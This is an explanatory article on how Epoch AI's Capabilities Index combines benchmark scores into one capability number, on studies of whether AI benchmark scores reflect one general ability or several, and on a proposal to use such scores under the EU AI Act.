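Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the capabilities, difficulties and slopes must all be estimated from the same table of scores. This can work even when some scores are missing. Suppose that every benchmark has a slope of 0.1, so a model that scores 90 percent is 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Model A scores 50 percent on an old test. Model B scores 90 percent on that test and 50 percent on a newer one, and model C scores 90 percent on the newer one. B is then 22 points above A, and C is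 22 points above B, so C is 44 points above A, although A and C have no test in common. With real data the slopes are unknown too, and each benchmark needs scores from several models of different capability.

The fit determines how much weight each benchmark score gets, whereas an average requires someone to choose the weights. A score has more influence on a model's estimated capability when the benchmark is steep, has little noise, and is neither too easy nor too hard for that model. Near a capability of 145, for example, an ARC-AGI score has about seven times as much influence as a WeirdML score if both are equally noisy, because influence grows with the square of the slope. As with an average, a high score on one benchmark can still make up for a low score on another.

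Standard IRT uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used one overall score per benchmark because question-by-question results aren't available for many benchmarks. They point out that using overall scores makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and published them separately, the same questions would count roughly twice as much.

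### How Epoch AI fits the index now

The index has no maximum, and its zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale with two anchor models, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

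The current fit is Bayesian. It initially treats all capabilities and difficulties within a very wide range as equally plausible, then finds which combinations would make the observed scores likely. This produces a probability distribution over each model's capability. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the 90 percent credible interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the benchmark scores alone.

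Real scores scatter around the curve, and the fit estimates separately how noisy each benchmark is. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With a noise level of 0.1, scores vary by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50 percent, but by only 6 around an expected score of 90 percent.

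To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside this range. The table compares this with the founding paper.

| | Founding paper (2025) | Present index |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting method | Least squares, with a penalty on extreme values | Bayesian |
| Fixed points | The benchmark WinoGrande, with difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
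| Measure of uncertainty | How far a value can move before the fit becomes 5% worse | 90% credible interval |
| Entry rule | Scores on at least four benchmarks | At least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Number of benchmarks | 38 | 41 |
| Reasoning settings | Separate entries | One score per model |

The figure of 41 comes from Epoch AI's *Overview*. Aigazine reported the change in the last row, saying the index now uses each model's strongest result across all settings. This makes the list easier to read, but it gives a model tested at many settings more chances to get a lucky result. It also hides how much computation the best result needed.

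### What the founding paper found

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the Rosetta Stone paper with funding from Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product.

As a basic check, Ho and colleagues tested how well a single number per model could reproduce the scores that went in. They used $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for, which averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A separate analysis of much the same data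 found a second component that reflected a similar pattern.

Ho and colleagues also ran a harder check, testing whether the capability estimates predict something outside the index. They used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both measures, fitted a line to about 60 percent of them, and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The $R^2$ was 0.75 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. It was 0.97 for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but with only about ten models. These results are good evidence that combining benchmarks removes some of the quirks of each one.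 They are weaker evidence that the index measures general capability, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and the index also contains many tests of coding and reasoning.

On the paper's original scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper's main text equates this rate with a doubling of time horizons every five months, but its conversion formula gives four months. Ho and colleagues also repeated the fit 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54, so the trend doesn't depend on a few particular tests.

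They were less certain about forecasts. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when developers widely adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The paper also estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The plausible range is wide, from no change to a fiftyfold fall, largely because the estimate uses only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. A method for detecting sudden accelerations worked on simulated data, but it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations that had no acceleration.

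Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks that major developers cite in their announcements with ten that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the cited benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the measured rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the result isn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily have missed a real effect. Developers can also train towards a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

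### The frontier in September 2026

Epoch AI's latest trend analysis uses data from 1 September 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out. It tracks frontier models, which had the highest ECI when they were released. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
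| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The frontier of reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the frontier of earlier, non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. The founding paper estimated a rate of 0.55 units a year. Judging by the distance between the two anchor models, that is roughly 13 points on the present scale, close to the newer estimate of 14 for reasoning models.

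Differences of a point or two mean little. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, which is over five months of progress at the current rate, and it overlaps almost completely with the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro. Some intervals are far wider, such as that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has an ECI of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) highlights GPT-4's record run at the top of the index. In the September data, that run lasted almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the run could have ended earlier or later.

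### What a point is worth

Epoch AI states that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The benchmark scores alone can't establish this, because they can show that one model is more capable than another, but the distance between the two depends on the curve Epoch AI chose.

A change of scale makes the problem clear. Replace every capability and difficulty with new values that double for every 10 ECI points:

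$$C' = 2^{C/10}, \qquad D' = 2^{D/10}$$

The expected score then becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + (D'/C')^{\,10\alpha/\ln 2}}$$

This formula gives the same expected score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one scale over the other. The frontier rises in a straight line by 14 points a year on the ECI, but grows exponentially on the new scale, multiplying by about 2.6 each year. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI and four times as capable on the new scale.

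Each extra ECI point adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of success on a given benchmark, but that amount differs between benchmarks. It is 0.08 on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI. This weakens any defense of the original scale based on the odds of success, because a point doesn't represent the same change in those odds on every benchmark.

The curve could also take a different shape. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent. Under the straight line, a rise from 85 to 95 percent takes the same gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 60 percent, whereas under the S-curve it takes three times as much. The two did almost equally well in cross-validation, which tests a formula on data held back from the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 for the straight line and 0.864 for the S-curve. The data therefore didn't show how far apart the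 models are in capability.

People's impressions of progress don't always match the scale. In a version of the fit that included older models, GPT-3 had a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62 and GPT-5 had 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much larger than the one before it, but many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem less of a leap, and that sparse data make the estimates for early models unreliable. Both explanations are plausible. A third is that people don't find equal distances on the scale equally impressive.

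Epoch AI accepts part of the objection. It says that an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values, and that other things we care about need not rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, for example, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. But Epoch AI also treats changes in the slope of the trend as signs of faster or slower progress, and these also depend on how the scale is spaced. The rate of 6 points a year comes from about 126 to 138 on the scale, and the rate of 14 comes from about 137 to 162, so the two ranges barely overlap. If points in the upper range represent smaller improvements than points in the lower range, some of the apparent speed-up disappears.

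This choice of scale doesn't affect the order of the models or their expected benchmark scores, and these are enough for many purposes. Epoch AI also cautions that the index measures how hard tasks are for AI models rather than for people. A puzzle that most children can solve has a high difficulty if most models fail it.

### Which scores are missing

A fit to an incomplete table of benchmark scores works best when the gaps are unrelated to how the models would have done. AI developers can bias the fit because they choose which results to announce and can leave out the benchmarks on which their models do badly.

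Suppose that a model performs at an ECI level of 154 on four benchmarks and 146 on four others of similar difficulty and slope. With all eight scores, its ECI would be about 150. If the developer published only the four better results and nobody else tested the model, its ECI would be 154. The four-point increase equals more than three months of progress at the current rate. The credible interval would not reflect this selection, because the four published scores agree with one another.

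Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick favourable results and that relying on their reports alone could bias the index. It therefore runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This should help most with prominent new models, which many groups test. For older benchmarks, Epoch AI filled gaps with scores from developers' own reports, so selective reporting may affect the early part of the trend more.

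Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index would make open models look closer in capability to closed ones than they are. Bayesian fitting can't correct for this, because a score raised by training on similar questions looks the same as one that reflects real ability.

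### Too few hard tests for the best models

The newest models are the hardest to place. By the formula, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI is between 10 and 90 percent only if its capability is between about 135 and 156. Claude Fable 5, with a capability of 162.5, has an expected score of about 97 percent, so ARC-AGI would probably not count towards the four scores the model needs to enter the index. WeirdML would, because its shallow slope keeps expected scores below 90 percent up to a capability of about 173.

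Scores near the ceiling are also less precise. On ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 52 percent adds 0.4 points, while going from 95 to 97 percent adds 2.5. Faulty questions make this worse. If 6 percent of the reference answers on such a benchmark were wrong and the fit didn't account for this, a model that answered everything correctly would score 94 percent. That score alone would put it at about 158.5, however capable it was.

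Harder benchmarks are the obvious remedy, but a new one yields few informative results at first because almost every model fails it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. When most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, it is hard to estimate where the curve starts to rise. The capability estimate for the first model to do well then depends on an uncertain estimate of the benchmark's difficulty.

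The interval widths are consistent with this. In Epoch AI's September data, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Part of the difference is because the intervals describe a model's position relative to the anchor models, and GPT-5.1 is very close to one of them on the scale.

A model's ECI can also change after publication, even if nobody tests the model again, because each new result affects the estimated benchmark difficulties. GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 at its high reasoning setting in an older Epoch AI table and 141.1 in the September data. The Artificial Analysis index has a more serious form of this problem. Anyone comparing two ECI values should take them from the same release.

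### A specialist tested only in its own field

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. The September data appears to include an example. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has an ECI of 95.6, while Yi-34B, a general model of almost the same size and with the same listed release date, has an ECI of 117.0. Their 90 percent intervals don't overlap. Different companies made the two models, so specialisation may not explain the whole gap.

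But the warning applies only to specialists tested outside their field. The formula and the entry rule suggest that a specialist tested only in its own field would get a high score. Epoch AI has not reported this; it is a deduction, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a mathematics model performs at an ECI level of 160 in mathematics and 120 in everything else. It takes four mathematics benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and scores about 73 percent on each. All four results are between 10 and 90 percent, so the model qualifies. Its ECI is about 160, the same as a model that performs at that level in everything.

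Now someone runs the model on four benchmarks in other fields, with the same difficulty and slope, and it scores about 5 percent on each. A simple least-squares fit to all eight results gives a capability of 145.5. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit would give a somewhat different figure, but the score would still fall sharply although the model hadn't changed. If a regulation covered every model above 155, it would apply to this one only if nobody had run the extra tests.

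The credible interval also does little to guard against this problem. The fit gives each model a single capability value, so it counts four mathematics tests as four separate pieces of evidence about that value, even though they all miss the same abilities. Adding more mathematics tests would narrow the interval and make the misleading score look more certain.

Choosing which models to include can prevent some of these cases. Ho and colleagues avoided models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, partly so that unrepresentative results wouldn't distort the estimates. That works for a research data set whose compilers know the models, but it would be awkward as a legal safeguard, because someone would have to judge whether a model is general before calculating its general capability score. A rule that each model must have scores in several fields would deal with the problem more directly.

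Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which show some of the differences between fields that the general score does not show. They keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate a model's capability using only its scores in the chosen field. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field. In its example, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere. Both indices use only benchmarks from the general index, while a separate cybersecurity index adds its own.

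These scores compare a model's strengths with those of other models. They can't show whether AI models as a group are better at mathematics than at software, because the method brings every field to the same overall level. If all models became much better at programming and nothing else, the software index wouldn't show programming as a common strength.

The separate indices would help a great deal with the made-up specialist once it had taken tests in other fields, because its mathematics score would be 160 and its general score about 145. Before then, both scores would be 160, as they would for an all-round model, and the only sign of a problem would be the missing software engineering score.

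## Studies of whether benchmark scores share one underlying dimension

The ECI gives each model a single capability value, which makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of benchmark also tend to do well on others. Since 2023, researchers have checked this with statistical methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They agree that scores on different benchmarks are usually positively correlated, but disagree about why and about how many abilities the scores reflect.

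### How principal component analysis works

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they do so perfectly, 0 when they show no tendency to, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds weighted sums of test scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. In a made-up example, five models take a mathematics test and a law test, and the average score on each is 50.

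| Model | Mathematics | Law | Distances from the average, added | Distances from the average, mathematics minus law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −30 | −10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −30 | +10 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 70 | +30 | −10 |
| E | 70 | 60 | +30 | +10 |

The two tests have a correlation of 0.8. PCA subtracts the average from each score and usually divides by the test's spread, so that a test with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate. It then finds the weighted sum that varies most between models, called the first principal component (PC1). Here PC1 gives both tests equal weight, as in the fourth column. The next component must be uncorrelated with PC1, so with two tests it can only be the difference, shown in the last column. Variance depends on squared distances, and 30 squared is nine times 10 squared, so PC1 accounts for 90 percent of the variance and the difference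 for 10 percent.

For $n$ tests with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, PC1 holds at least this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{r}}{n}$$

A plain sum of the standardised scores already captures that much, and PC1 can't do worse.

PC1 describes only differences between models. If all five models gained 20 points in mathematics, the average would also rise by 20, but the last two columns would stay the same. The result also depends on which models are compared. D and E have the same sum and differ only in the last column, so someone who compared just these two would find no general component.

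A specialist that scored 100 in mathematics and 30 in law would get +30 on the sum, the same as D and E. Its difference would be +70, while the other models lie between −10 and +10. PC1 therefore doesn't distinguish a specialist from an all-rounder, but the remaining components can, provided that the specialist has taken the law test. People often read PC1 as general capability, and one proposal for applying the EU AI Act uses it to identify high-impact capabilities.

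Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, is a close relative of PCA in which hidden abilities, called factors, produce the scores:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists a model's scores, and $f$ lists its hidden abilities. The loadings in $L$ show how strongly each test is linked to each ability, and $e$ is the error in each score. PCA has no error term, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis, argues that this makes PCA fit the particular benchmarks in the data too closely.

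### The early studies and their different counts

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82 percent of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three-factor description fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian method that works better with small samples produced much the same three factors.

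Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac had expected four abilities from CHC theory, but an analysis with those four gave no usable result. The data instead fitted a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variance, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. They suggest that the correlations are higher than in people because long tests contain little noise and models don't get tired. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities, with no spatial reasoning.

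The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. The models averaged 33 and 31 percent on the two sets, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so chance probably distorted the models' rankings. A low correlation between two tests therefore does not by itself show that they measure separate abilities.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) focused more on prediction than on the structure of abilities. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes built in a similar way). The first principal component (PC1) explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. PC1 was a weighted average of all the benchmarks,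 the second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

Their observational scaling laws use these components to connect training compute with performance on other tasks:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$\ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

In the first formula, $S_m$ lists the component scores of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently the model's family turns compute into capability. In the second formula, $E_m$ is the model's error rate on the task researchers want to predict, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family. Within a family, PC1 rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. This held even for families trained mainly on code, such as StarCoder.

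| | Burnell and colleagues | Ilić and Gignac | Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 29 | 591 | 77 |
| Tests | 27 | 12 | 8 |
| Method | Factor analysis | Factor analysis | PCA |
| Result | Three factors, 82% together | One general factor, 65.6%, and one narrower factor | PC1 nearly 80%, first three components about 97% |

The results are more alike than the numbers of factors suggest. The largest of Burnell and colleagues' three factors explained only 33 percent of the variance, but they had rotated the factors, a standard step that spreads the variance more evenly and makes each factor easier to interpret. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above, PC1 would have explained at least 58 percent of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac's tests, it would have explained at least 75 percent.

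The choice of tests and models probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included both tasks that measure text prediction directly and instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests. The smallest GPT-3 model scored −0.51 on the language modelling factor, where 0 is the average, and its instruction-tuned counterpart scored −4.00. Their reasoning scores were almost the same, at −0.57 and −0.54. Ruan and colleagues' main analysis had no direct tests of text prediction and no instruction-tuned models, so it couldn't have found this split.

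The ADeLe Team, which favours measuring 18 abilities separately, adds a more general reason. If nearly every model in a sample has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the ability does not distinguish the models, so no factor appears for it. The number of factors can therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

### Evidence from newer benchmarks

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a strong common dimension in more recent data. In Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. The paper interprets this to mean that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, which is a reason to build different kinds of tests.

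Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the models. The median across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. This gap would probably be much larger if each field required its own ability. The method note on the same page gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the two category figures.

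Some of these correlations rest on very little data, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time by chance. Epoch AI also warns that the range of release dates affects the correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. If a benchmark covers only recent models, its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

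Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the ECI. The analysis kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score using the five most similar cases. PC1 explained about half the variance, well below the shares in the earlier studies, probably because the benchmarks were more varied and the models closer together in ability. The twelve benchmarks that contributed most to PC1 all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so PC1 was again close to a plain average.

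The next component was of borderline statistical significance, barely larger than one would expect from random data of the same shape. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer or building factories in the video game Factorio, relative to their results on video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Epoch AI chose the label after seeing this pattern, so the analysis did not test it as a prediction. The pattern does fit Anthropic's known work at the time on coding and longer jobs with software tools.

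### Model size and release date

Scores on two unrelated tests will correlate if something else raises both. For language models, the obvious candidate is scale, since larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that Ilić and Gignac's general factor and Ruan and colleagues' PC1 are both largely proxies for model size. If so, they would be poor measures of ability, because a model's parameter count would provide most of the same information without running a benchmark.

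The thesis proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its abilities and those abilities affect its scores, with an error term for each test. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this statistical model removed the dominant factor. It also fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and predicted scores on tests not used in the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

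Size appears to be only part of the explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, so a linear relationship with size accounts for about 29 percent of the variance in that factor. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores how much data a model learned from. It also doesn't show how model families differ in the capability they get from the same training compute.

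Release date raises a similar problem, which Krakauer (2026) examined in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* with 19 models and five benchmarks. Date alone explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each benchmark. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. PC1's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others too, and general progress over time can't account for all of the correlation.

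Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, PC1 explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among the next seven, and 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards. A weakening is plausible because developers have begun to train for particular skills, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges.

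Krakauer also argues for specialisation beneath the general factor, but on weaker evidence. After he subtracted PC1 from the scores, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. After that subtraction, however, a model that does better than PC1 predicts on one benchmark must do worse than predicted on others. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, the average is therefore about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are better evidence. Competition mathematics still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and school mathematics with short programming tasks (0.53), which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

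### One ability or many that rise together

Epoch AI's essay offers two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for the large first component. In the deep explanation, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once and the scores rise together.

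Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have one general ability or separate abilities that developers improve together. Suppose three developers spend one, two and three million dollars respectively on mathematics training, and each spends the same amount on law training. Their mathematics and law scores will be strongly correlated even if mathematics training does nothing for law. Psychologists have had a similar argument for more than a century. Charles Spearman proposed a single general intelligence in 1904, and Godfrey Thomson countered in 1916 that a general factor also appears when different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities.

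The two explanations lead to different predictions about specialised models. If there is one deep ability, intensive training in biology should also improve a model's law and programming, so it would be very hard to build a model that was excellent in biology and poor at everything else. An outstanding biology score would then be good evidence of general capability. If abilities are separate, a developer can build such a model by leaving out training in the other fields, and a high biology score is only weak evidence of ability in those fields.

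Some AI systems have been good at only one task, while others have been good at many. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, yet they outperformed many programs built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on coding with tools didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues' results on instruction tuning also suggest separate abilities. Instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain if there is only one ability. Epoch AI thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since much of it would be unnecessary if any training improved models broadly. But developers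 might spend the money even if the training also helped in other fields.

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions no model has seen, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. If one ability determines performance on every task, the most capable models should do best even at a task nobody trained them for, but if abilities are separate, general capability should predict little. This is difficult to test because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the relationship between general capability and benchmark scores look weaker than it is.

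An experiment on training would avoid both problems. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one further on mathematics alone, and test both on law, programming and translation. Burnell and colleagues similarly suggest altering a model in various ways and running each version on the same tasks. Mathematics training would probably help a good deal in physics and very little in translation.

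### Profiles of abilities

A profile reports several abilities separately. A summer 2026 extension of the ECI fits four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks with software tools, and older question-answering tests. It adds groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People find visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and do badly on GPQA Diamond, where skilled non-specialists score 22 percent and the best model about 95 percent. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can reproduce both orders of difficulty.

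The four-ability version predicted held-back scores much better than a single-ability version did. But only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. The results therefore support using more than one scale more strongly than they support these particular four.

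ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) uses 18 abilities that its designers chose in advance, rather than extracting abilities from the scores. They include attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. For each ability, experts wrote a scale for rating how much of it a question demands. A model's profile records how its success rate falls as each demand rises. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, researchers compare its profile with the question's demands. The ADeLe Team objects that an ECI value depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, whereas ADeLe's demand levels stay fixed.

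The team tested this on 15 models, with OpenAI's o1 among the newest. It measured accuracy as how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The average across the 15 models was 82 percent for new questions from familiar tasks and 80 percent for tasks that were new to the predictor. Such a small drop is a good result. But to show that a profile is worth the extra work, one would also need to know how well a single ability score predicts the same answers.

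The team also used the 18 scales to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they do. For each of 14 benchmarks, it listed the abilities the designers claimed to test and those the questions measured. The best overlap was 40 percent, for SciBench, a science benchmark. Nine of the 14 had no overlap, including one made from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. If designers' descriptions are this unreliable, sorting benchmarks into mathematics, coding and reasoning is a poor way to find out whether those abilities are separate.

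Language models can have only one to three abilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others, although the ADeLe Team argues that these two claims are inconsistent. PCA counts the ways models differ from each other and leaves out any pattern they all share. If every model is very good at chemistry questions and poor at visual puzzles, a single component can still capture nearly all the differences between them. The jaggedness appears only when models are compared with people, which is why adding human test-takers to the ECI made such a difference.

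The ECI predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, which supports using a single number. Ruan and colleagues used a few components, and data on models weaker than GPT-3.5, to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Programming ability was especially important for those tasks, so this result supports using a few numbers rather than one.

High percentages of explained variance also make a single score seem more precise than it is. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of about 20 points, and the general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance. The unexplained part still had a standard deviation of about 12 points. A single score is therefore accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but too rough for choosing between two strong models for legal work.

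## The proposal to identify high-impact capabilities under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. For now, training compute is the main test of whether those duties apply. A 2025 study for the European Commission proposed a test based on PC1, the first principal component of benchmark scores. The study includes a formula and results for 33 models, so readers can work out which of them the test would cover.

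### What the law requires

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in ..." general-purpose models. A general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators are to evaluate these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, mentions several of these, such as the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to.

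Article 51 of the EU AI Act also contains the compute rule, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, evaluate the model, protect it with strong cybersecurity and report serious incidents. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the burden of proof is on the developer. Benchmark scores can therefore affect a model's legal status even without an official benchmark test.

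The definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't specify how many models count as the "most advanced", or how to classify a model that beats the leaders in chemistry but trails them in everything else. Recital 111 adds that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, so a single score would have to predict all three.

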